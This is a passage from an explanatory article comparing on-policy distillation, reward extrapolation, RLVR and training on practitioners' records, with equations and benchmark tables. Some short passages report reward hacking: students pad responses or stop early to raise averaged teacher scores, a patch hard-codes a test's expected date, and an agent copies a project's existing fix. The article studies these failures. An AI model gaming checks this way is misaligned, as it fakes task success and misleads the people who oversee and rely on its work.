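Apart from a constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to 1, the right-hand side is again a negative KL divergence. It is largest when the student matches a new target:

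$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_T(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

The target is the teacher when $\lambda = 1$, and lies between the reference and the teacher when $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is above 1, the target goes past the teacher in the direction that training had already moved the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues call this reward extrapolation.

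Take a question with one right and one wrong answer, and let $\lambda = 2$. If the reference was right 50% of the time and training raised the teacher to 80%, the right answer gets a weight of 0.8²/0.5 = 1.28 and the wrong one 0.2²/0.5 = 0.08. The student's target is 1.28/1.36, or 94%. But if training had lowered the teacher to 40%, the weights would be 0.32 and 0.72, and the target would fall to 31%:

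| | Reference | Teacher | Target, λ = 1.25 | Target, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training helped | 50% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Training hurt | 50% | 40% | 38% | 31% |

Extrapolation amplifies whatever changes training made to the teacher, good or bad. It therefore helps if training improved the teacher on most questions, which reinforcement learning against a good verifier should do. In theory, if training maximises a reward $r$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Substituting this policy for the teacher makes the student's new target proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta}$. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the student is trained towards the policy that reinforcement learning with a weaker penalty would have produced. This is only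 an approximation for the teachers in the experiments, because Yang, Liu and colleagues trained them without a penalty.

### One student, two beaten teachers

They made two teachers from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by training one copy on mathematics and another on programming, with rewards for correct answers and passing tests. They then trained the original model on both teachers' scores for 50 steps. The results are averages over four mathematics competitions and three sets of programming problems:

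| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Specialist teacher in that field | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, fine-tuned on teachers' trajectories | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Student, plain on-policy distillation | 46.4% | 60.6% |
| Student, extrapolation with λ = 1.25 | 47.7% | 62.0% |

With extrapolation, one student beat both specialist teachers in their own fields on all seven tests. A student trained without extrapolation scored close to its teachers, as the derivation predicts. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher to 46.9%, while a student that learned only mathematics from the original teacher, with extrapolation, reached 48.0% in 50 steps, so the student's lead was not simply due to the teacher stopping training too early.

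The margins are small, though, and they shrink in mathematics when the teachers are better. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, the teachers scored 51.9% and 63.1%, and the student scored 52.5% and 64.4%. The method also works only with mild exaggeration. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and results could get worse, probably because the student learned to favor tokens on which the teacher and the reference happened to differ by a large factor. Responses also grew longer as $\lambda$ rose.

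Both teachers started as the same model as the student, so the student could represent everything they had learned, and the teacher and reference differed only because of reinforcement learning. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7% in mathematics, extrapolation still helped, but it raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score only from 42.6% to 45.3% and a 1.7-billion-parameter student's from 23.1% to 25.4%.

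When the teacher is a different model, comparing it with the student's starting point mixes what the teacher learned in training with every other difference between the two. Yang, Liu and colleagues got better results by using the teacher's earlier version as the reference, when it was available. Other methods copy only the change that training made in the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that adds this change to the student's starting scores for each token, and notes that if the teacher and student started as the same model, the result is the teacher again. Copying the change doesn't take a student past its teacher unless the developer also enlarges that change.

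### Two ceilings

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026), from September, measured how far the plain method takes small students. The researchers used Qwen3-8B to teach three smaller models from the same family, both with and without a long reasoning phase before the answer. They tested each student 32 or 48 times per problem on three sets of mathematics problems. "Many attempts" in this table means the share of problems that a student solved at least once in all those tries:

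| Student | Before: one attempt | Before: many attempts | After: one attempt | Teacher: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answers | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 59.5% |
| 1.7B, direct answers | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.6B, direct answers | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 59.5% |
| 4B, long reasoning | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.7% |
| 1.7B, long reasoning | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 85.7% |
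| 0.6B, long reasoning | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 85.7% |

The researchers describe two ceilings on the distilled student's accuracy. One is the teacher's accuracy, and smaller students stayed further below it. The other is the accuracy the student could already reach before training when given many attempts. In all 27 combinations of student, test and training method, the distilled student's accuracy on a single attempt stayed below this second ceiling.

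One attempt would not be expected to do better than 48, so that comparison alone is weak evidence of a limit. Stronger evidence is that problems the student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the improvement. The share of problems solved at least once in many attempts usually changed by about 10 percentage points or less, but for the 4-billion-parameter student with long reasoning, it rose from 40% to 70% on AIME 2026. The problems a student could solve before training therefore usually, but not always, limit what it can solve afterwards.

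*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The distilled students outperformed the original 1.7-billion-parameter model at up to about 64 attempts, but the original caught up with more attempts. Distillation had mostly reduced the number of attempts the model needed to find solutions it could already reach.

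The teacher scores only what the student writes, so an approach the student never tries gets no score. *Solving Without Stopping* found an odd case of this in the long reasoning phase. Small students no longer ended their reasoning and kept writing until they hit the length limit, even after the correct value had appeared in their text. When a student did end its reasoning, the teacher's scores generally supported the stop, but they could not suggest a better place for one. Along a typical response that ran on, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Training kept the stops that led to right answers and removed the others, and before training, only 4% of the smallest student's stops had led to a right answer.

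### When the teacher's scores mislead

A high score means that the teacher assigns a token a high probability, but a likely token may not be useful. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared four teachers for the same 1.7-billion-parameter student. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning was the best of the four at mathematics but the worst teacher, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best teacher was a model of the student's size, also trained with reinforcement learning.

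To find out why, the researchers measured the average score per token on the student's correct attempts and subtracted the average on its wrong ones. With the strongest teacher, the difference was negative throughout training, so following its scores led the student away from right answers. With the most successful teacher, the difference began negative and later became positive. As with copied traces, a good teacher must be compatible with its student as well as capable.

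The student can also raise its score without solving anything. Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher finds the student's behaviour likely. But many implementations average the scores over the length of the attempt. If a wrong attempt of 200 tokens averages −0.5, adding 800 tokens of harmless filler that score zero raises the average to −0.1. In some experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, responses grew until they hit the length limit. In others, the student wrote a confident opening sentence and stopped. In both cases, the average score rose while accuracy fell. Limiting the size of individual scores prevented both problems.

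In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took 512 of a student's attempts at mathematics problems, found the token in each where the student and teacher disagreed most, and replaced it with the teacher's first choice. The student then finished the solution alone. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. A teacher may choose a step from which it could finish the solution but the student can't.

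### Adding the result of the attempt

For tasks with a verifier, the developer can also check whether the student's attempt worked, and use the result to correct the teacher's scores or to try to make the student better than the teacher.

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *SMOPD*, combined distillation with a reward. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model mainly to be useful and another mainly to be harmless. A third copy, the student, learned from an equal mixture of the two teachers' probabilities and from a reward for its own finished responses. Two other models, trained on human preferences, judged the responses. The teachers scored 5.500 and 5.522 overall. A student trained on the teachers alone scored 5.544, one trained on the reward alone scored 5.498, and one trained on both scored 5.639. Once the student matches the mixture of teachers, distillation can no longer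 improve it, but the reward still can.

The same two judges supplied the rewards and the final scores, so part of the gain may come from learning what those judges score highly. Results were more mixed on a second task, calling software tools in a required format. The student scored 2.740, slightly below one of its teachers at 2.746. But on a separate test of tool use, the student scored 87.1% and its teachers 80.9% and 80.2%.

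Adding the signals together doesn't always help. Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, found that adding a reward for correct answers raised a mathematics student's average only from 64.71% to 64.75%. The reward is a single number for a whole attempt, and the teacher's thousands of token scores swamped it. They used the verifier instead to decide how far to extrapolate on each problem. The student makes four attempts, and the researchers calculate the correlation, $c$, between the verifier's results and how strongly the teacher prefers each attempt compared with the reference. The target becomes

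$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_T^{\,1+\lambda c}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,-\lambda c}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the plain method. The value of $c$ is positive when the teacher scores successful attempts higher, which moves the target past the teacher, and negative when it scores failed attempts higher, which moves the target back towards the reference. In the earlier example, where training had lowered the teacher from 50% to 40%, fixed extrapolation gave a target of 38%. With $\lambda = 0.25$ and a correlation of −1, the target is 42%, slightly better than the teacher.

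When the teacher and student started as the same 4-billion-parameter model, the teacher averaged 64.16% over eight mathematics tests. The student averaged 64.71% with plain distillation, 65.25% with fixed extrapolation and 66.38% with the version that used the verifier. The verifier made no difference on about 65% of problems, because all four attempts succeeded or all four failed. That left no correlation to calculate, so the researchers used fixed extrapolation instead. When the same teacher taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the verifier version again did best, but the student's 53.32% was far below the teacher's score.

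The verifier can also be used to filter the teacher's scores. In Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues' *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student learns from a successful attempt only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and from a failed one only if the teacher assigns it a lower probability. This avoids discouraging a correct solution merely because the teacher would have solved the problem differently. A 1.5-billion-parameter student with a 14-billion-parameter teacher averaged 46.9% over six tests, compared with 44.0% for plain distillation and about 63% for the teacher. The student also became worse at following instructions than before training. The method removes misleading training signals, but those it keeps still move the student towards the teacher, so it does not by itself set a higher target.

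Sabbaghi and colleagues make the decision for each token, and ask whether the teacher's choice would help this particular student. Let $V(h)$ be the student's chance of success from situation $h$, and $Q(h,a)$ its chance if the next token is $a$ and it then continues alone. The advantage of that token is

$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

The method trains the student to produce the teacher's preferred tokens more often, in proportion to this advantage, and to produce those with a negative advantage less often. Trying every alternative would take far too much computation, so the method estimates the advantages from the student's ordinary attempts and their results.

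They also compared the effect of one small training step, of size $\eta$, under each method. The average advantage of the updated student's next token, with $\mathbb{E}_T$ the average over the teacher's choices, is

$$\text{plain: } \frac{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_T[A]}{1+\eta} \qquad\qquad \text{weighted: } \frac{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_T[A^2]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_T[A]}$$

The plain version is negative whenever the teacher's choices hurt this student on average, which can happen even if the teacher is the better model. The weighted version is a square, which is never negative, so a small enough weighted step can't lower the student's success rate, even when the student already equals its teacher. Plain distillation stops at that point, but the weighted version can keep improving the student as long as some of the teacher's likely tokens lead to success more often than others. In a two-step task the researchers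 constructed, plain distillation lowers the success rate even with an added reward, whatever fixed weight the teacher's scores have.

In the paper's experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 35.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 32.6% for the better of two plain versions of distillation and 22.3% for reinforcement learning alone. The comparison omits the teacher's own score, so it supports the method's advantage over plain distillation but not the claim that a student can exceed its teacher.

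The teacher can also be a copy of the student that is given privileged information (information available only in training, such as the correct solution). With such a teacher, Qwen3-8B's score on the same competition rose from 27.5% to 52.1% with weighting and to 41.7% without it. But on a set of 50 biology questions, the weighted method lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 36% to 32%, while the unweighted version raised it to 44%.

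## What does reward from an environment add?

Some methods in the previous section corrected the teacher's scores using the result of the student's attempt. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the teacher and trains on the result alone. The teacher's scores therefore no longer limit the student, but the student can learn only from tasks it sometimes solves.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

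Much of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a model's attempts at one task with each other. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the calendar bug and the tests pass for four of them. Those four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

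The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The updated model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and it usually penalises the model for drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

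Apart from that penalty, training maximises the average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a task, $y$ is an attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. Plain distillation stops changing the student once it matches its teacher, but the formula for $J$ doesn't include a teacher, so $J$ can keep rising until every attempt passes. If a teacher fixes the calendar bug 30% of the time, a student that has reached 30% still has passing and failing attempts to compare, so it can keep improving.

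The reward signal is crude because it credits every step of a passing attempt, including mistakes such as opening the wrong file. Useful steps appear more often in passing attempts than in failing ones, so the errors in credit tend to cancel out, but only over many attempts.

### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail, they have the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all 16 pass. For a model with success rate $p$ and a group of $n$ attempts, Pu, Li and colleagues give the chance of a mixed group in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026):

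$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 30% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 81% |

At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct one only 15% of the time. When it does, there is usually only one, which gets an advantage of 3.9 while each failure gets −0.26. The update then depends heavily on one attempt, which may have succeeded by luck.

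Pu and colleagues tried larger groups of attempts on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday applications. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only 90 tasks, without a teacher's trajectories. The model averaged 79.5% on the test tasks after training with groups of 32, and 63.1% with groups of 8. Part of the gap may come from the amount of training, because the run with groups of 8 had a quarter as many attempts in total. Earlier researchers had left out the hardest tasks after finding that they harmed training, but with groups of 32, leaving them out lowered the score to 73.5%.

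Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests is another way to create reward differences within a group of failed attempts. But it can reward an approach that passes the easy tests and can never pass the rest. In the AppWorld experiment, partial credit gave 77.7%, so it didn't help once the groups were large.

A developer can also begin with easier tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's reach give it no signal, and proposes a curriculum to fix this. An invented example shows why this could work. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time. It completes the task about six times in a million, so it almost never receives a reward. On tasks with two steps, it succeeds 9% of the time, and 78% of groups of 16 attempts contain both successes and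 failures. If practice on the short tasks raises the success rate on each step to 90%, and the skill carries over, the model completes the ten-step task 35% of the time.

### One base model, trained both ways

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the experiment that started the comparison between distillation and RLVR. Researchers at DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from their large base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. They rewarded correct answers and the use of a set format that separated the reasoning from the answer. Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote among its attempts raised that to 86.7%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its steps and tried alternative approaches.

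The base model had probably been trained on such reasoning already. Its training text contained many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, and the researchers acknowledge that it included a significant volume of reasoning traces. As a check, they applied the same method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without such traces, though this much smaller model scored far below R1-Zero.

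DeepSeek then built R1 itself by combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples, and used R1 as a teacher. To compare the two methods, the researchers took one 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on 800,000 examples produced with R1:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1, the teacher |
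|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy won every test but scored below its teacher on all of them. R1 got much of its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on a far larger base model. Distillation was thus the cheaper way to pass that ability on, but it needed a teacher that already had it. The researchers draw a similar conclusion. They also expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled models substantially, but left that for others to try. Several groups have since repeated the comparison.

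Comparisons between distillation and reinforcement learning depend on the test and on how well each model was trained. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 920 R1 traces scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. DAPO-32B, the best of three models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, scored 50.6% after training on 17,000 problems. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite order, with an average of 93.6% for DAPO and 91.4% for DeepSeek's distilled model. Scores that high suggest easier problems, on which a better teacher helps less. A third model, also trained with reinforcement learning, averaged 85.1%, probably because its training questions were too easy.

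### Does the reward create new abilities?

A higher score on one attempt could mean that a model has learned something new, or only that it does more reliably what it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem before and after RLVR, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In a training run by the researchers, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

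Because a model with hundreds of tries will sometimes guess a numerical answer, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems, and for five of the six competition problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a set of tests. The base models also gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had concentrated probability on reasoning paths the base models already had.

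In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. To test what it had gained from its teacher, they trained another student only on the teacher's answers to questions that the base model could already solve in some of its attempts. They argue that this student could copy the teacher's way of reasoning but got no new knowledge. Its accuracy on one attempt improved a lot, but it did not solve more problems than the base model when given many attempts. They conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's model was also trained on 800,000 examples from several subjects, so the amount and variety of its data could explain part of the difference between the two students.

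Kim and colleagues also explain how RLVR can make a model stop solving problems that it sometimes solved before. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, that problem has no influence on the update. An update that helps with easier problems in the same batch can then make the rare solution to the hard one even rarer. Of the problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts, 17% were never solved after training. Of those it had solved 65 to 128 times, 83% moved into a higher range of success counts.

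Yet one of their experiments suggests that RLVR does more than select among existing answers. When they fine-tuned the base model on its own correct solutions, as in rejection sampling, its test score rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. RLVR raised it to 74.8%. They then fine-tuned the base model on solutions from the RLVR version, and it scored 74.2%. The RLVR version started as a copy of the base model, but it was a better teacher because its solutions therefore contained something useful that the base model's own correct solutions lacked.

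### Longer training and longer tasks

Later work has not settled the dispute, but it has clarified where each side is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports Yue's side, arguing that RLVR without an outside source of exploration can only exploit, preserve or lose solutions the base model already contains.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* instead tracks individual problems. Its researchers collected problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and tested them again throughout training. Some became solvable. At the same time a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain in the total. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. (Eight failures do not rule out a success later.)

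Many experiments may also have ended too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the criticism that researchers often stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has time to find new approaches. Training for longer can be difficult, though. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), one run's score on competitive programming suddenly dropped, and other runs stalled. The researchers got training going again by clearing the optimiser's stored state and penalising drift from the current model instead of an earlier one.

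In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model with a trillion parameters. The share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while training kept making it more reliable. They call these two stages discovery and sharpening. Their account would explain why researchers who look at different stages disagree. But *Ring-Zero* also describes the first stage as unlocking dormant abilities, so it is unclear how much of what the model discovered was new to it. The trillion-parameter model learned more from each attempt than one with 104 billion parameters, and reached a higher level.

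The clearest case of a new strategy comes from a small, controlled task. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid short solutions that the original rarely found within 1,024. The steps it learned also worked with new variables, and in one pattern that training never required. In their controlled experiments, fine-tuning a model on successful attempts helped at first, but progress then stalled and the model produced many invalid shortcuts. Whether a new strategy appeared depended on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning began. In their account, the base model already has weak versions of the component procedures, and reinforcement learning combines them into a reliable strategy.

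This explains much of the disagreement. In the ten-step example, the base model could do each step, but it would not produce the complete solution in any number of attempts a developer would pay for. If a base model already solves a short mathematics problem once in a hundred tries, RLVR can only make it solve the problem more reliably. On long tasks, RLVR has more room to assemble something that the base model would almost never produce.

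Pu and colleagues offer some support from experiments with agents. Their AppWorld model scored 86.9% in a single run, while the base model solved 58.9% of the tasks at least once in four. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software, excluding every project in the test. It averaged 47.9% with one attempt, while the base model solved 43.8% within four. In both cases, a developer who ran the base model four times and always picked the best attempt would still have scored lower than the trained model did with one. But four attempts are far fewer than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used, so the base model might still be able to solve the remaining tasks with more attempts.

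### A weaker teacher can still help

Demonstrations can give a student its first successes on a task, after which it can learn from rewards. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on software bugs. It started from 101 real issues and trained a model to plant new bugs in the repaired code. A student with 30 billion parameters made four attempts to fix each new bug. In a trial with 63 planted bugs, the student failed every attempt on 47 bugs and passed every attempt on 3. Only the other 13, which had mixed results, gave any signal for training on rewards. A teacher solved 17 of the 47 at least once.

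These results determine how the method uses each bug. If the student fails every attempt at a bug and the teacher fixes it in at least two of four attempts, the student trains on the teacher's successful trajectories. The student then attempts the bugs again. Those it now fixes sometimes, but less often than the teacher, become tasks for reinforcement learning. In the trial, the researchers fine-tuned the student for 12 steps and retested it on five bugs it had always failed to fix. It could now fix three of them some of the time.

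In one experiment, the teacher solved 192 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, slightly fewer than the 199 the student solved before training. On the 688 tasks that the teacher and both versions of the student completed, the teacher solved 192, while the student solved 195 before training and 208 afterwards. Those 208 included 25 that neither the teacher nor the untrained student had solved. The teacher was still useful because it could fix some bugs that the student could not, and the tests showed which ones.

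The improvement is small, at 13 tasks or about two percentage points, but it is notable because the student started slightly ahead of its teacher. The 25 new successes overstate what the student learned, because coding agents solve somewhat different tasks each time they run. In a similar experiment with a stronger teacher, the student solved 65 new tasks but failed 44 that it had solved before training. Running the untrained student several times would show how many of the 25 tasks it could have solved with more tries.

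The student still scored below the stronger teacher. After a warm-up on another model's trajectories and two rounds of the method, the student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%, while the teacher scored 38.5%. The student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks unlike those it had trained on, rose from 11.0% to 17.2%. Distillation alone did almost as well on SWE-bench Pro (30.8%) but lowered the Terminal-Bench score to 9.8%. Starting from 1,000 real issues instead of 101 raised the best SWE-bench Pro score only from 32.0% to 33.3%.

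### What the reward costs

RLVR needs an environment in which a model can try the same task many times from a clean start. Pu and colleagues ran 259,200 attempts at their 90 AppWorld tasks, averaging about 42 turns each and using about 2,690 hours of processor time in total. The environment also has to be reliable. If a server crashes, the verifier records a failure even when the attempt was sound. Runs levelled off near 47% before the researchers fixed such faults, and comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards. They also learned to remove attempts ended by a server fault, so that these did not count as failures.

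Slow tests also limited R1. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. On 500 SWE-bench tasks, R1 scored 49.2%, not far above the 42.0% of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without R1's reasoning training. On AIME 2024, where checking an answer takes an instant, R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%.

Verifier errors do more damage in RLVR than in filtering. When a developer filters a fixed teacher's outputs, a faulty test lets through whatever bad attempts the teacher makes. In RLVR, an attempt that wrongly passes also makes the student more likely to produce similar attempts in the next round. Suppose the tests for the calendar bug check a single date. A patch that just returns the expected answer for that date is easier to find than a real fix, and it gets the full reward. If it is the only one of 16 attempts to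 pass, its advantage is 3.9, and the update pushes the model strongly towards the trick. Researchers call this reward hacking. In Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 Max often copied the existing fix from a project's history. An agent that did this in training would also get the full reward.

DeepSeek's researchers used fixed rules and tests to reward reasoning tasks, because a model under large-scale training tends to find ways to exploit a trained reward model. No such rules exist for helpfulness, so there they used reward models trained on preferences. They limited these to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps led to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* describes reinforcement learning at scale as an open problem for tasks such as writing, where a reliable reward is hard to build.

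A model can also get worse at things the reward doesn't measure. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was often hard to read. It scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions, below the base model's 58.6%. A reward for keeping to one language made R1's reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered its performance. For R1, the researchers also added several thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, and more fine-tuning and preference rewards later. R1's score for following instructions reached 83.3%.

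## What do records of practitioners' work add?

A model trained on rewards learns only what the verifier checks. Suppose the company behind the calendar program decided last year to store all-day events as plain dates, because an earlier fix that adjusted time zones had corrupted customers' exports. A new patch that adjusts time zones could pass every test and corrupt exports again. A stronger model's outputs would not reflect this decision either, because it appears only in the company's own records.

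Records of practitioners' work can supply such information, but they are messy and leave out most of the reasoning. The practitioners are also teachers, and a student can copy their mistakes.

### What the records contain

The calendar company's history could show a model the abandoned time-zone patch, a reviewer's comment explaining why plain dates are safer, and the customer complaints that arrived a month after the first fix. A teacher model's trajectory also contains failed attempts, but only that model's own. The trajectory usually ends when the tests pass, so it can't show that a fix caused trouble later.

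Developers often correct coding agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers working in more than 700 public repositories. In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts. Including interruptions raises the figure to 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Across all agents, 59.4% of the code they wrote survived into the developers' commits, and developers chose not to keep most of the rest.

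Despite the pushback, a language model that judged each session gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. Much of the pushback was part of getting to an acceptable result, and each correction attaches a practitioner's judgement to a particular piece of work, a detail that a passing test doesn't provide. The exact percentages are less certain, because language models also classified the prompts, and the developers were early adopters who had agreed to publish their sessions.

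### What they lack

A recording shows that an engineer opened a file but not why. The engineer may have suspected a fault there or been looking for something else. People also click the wrong button, repeat a search or answer a message halfway through a task, and the recording doesn't mark those steps as irrelevant.

A record also doesn't prove that the work was good. In some of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both contributed. Yet an automated scan found that the commits from the agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, nearly four times the rate for code that developers wrote themselves. The developers may have accepted more code because they checked it less. A model trained to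 produce whatever developers accept could learn to write the same vulnerabilities.

### People are teachers too

The limits on imitation also apply to copying people. A student that perfectly copied one engineer would be no better than that engineer, but a student trained on records from many engineers could benefit from combining them, as described earlier.

AI companies in the West already train models on the work of human teachers. Data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay experts in fields like mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In the dispute over Chinese companies copying American models, one argument is that both sides distil, the Americans from paid experts and the Chinese from American models. On this view, Chinese companies could hire their own experts, and copy models mainly because it is much cheaper and gives much of the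 same quality.

The argument is right about the method, since supervised fine-tuning works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. The source still matters when the person or the model has information the other lacks. An expert's solution to a standard problem adds little if a frontier model can already solve it, but no public model could have learned the calendar company's decision about dates.

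Such information could let a weaker student beat a frontier model at one company's work. Suppose 80% of the calendar company's bugs are ordinary and 20% depend on its private conventions:

| | Ordinary bugs | Bugs that depend on conventions | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 70% | 10% | 58% |
| Student trained on the company's records | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Frontier model with the conventions in its prompt | 70% | 50% | 66% |

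The student in this invented example is a worse programmer than the frontier model but fixes more of the company's bugs because it knows the company's conventions. It loses that lead once somebody writes the conventions down and gives them to the frontier model. The case for training on records is therefore strongest where the knowledge is scattered through years of work or hard to put into words.

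### From videos to actions

The most direct way to use a record is to train a model to repeat what the person did. Song, Song and colleagues (2025) did this with YouTube tutorials in *Watch and Learn*. The videos show the screen but don't record mouse and keyboard input, so the researchers first had to work out which action produced each change on screen.

The researchers trained a model to predict the action between two consecutive screenshots, such as a click at a certain position or a typed word. To produce the training data, a program browsed web pages automatically and recorded about 600,000 examples of a screen, an action and the next screen. The researchers then applied the model to 53,125 tutorials covering 69 applications, with no labelling by hand. By comparison, they report that an earlier project took six months and more than $32,000 to collect 22,000 tasks from human annotators.

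They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on the results and tested them on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a Linux desktop, and WindowsAgentArena, a similar set for Windows. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same videos with labels from an older method, TongUI:

| Model and test | Before training | TongUI's labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL on OSWorld | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
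| UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 on WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

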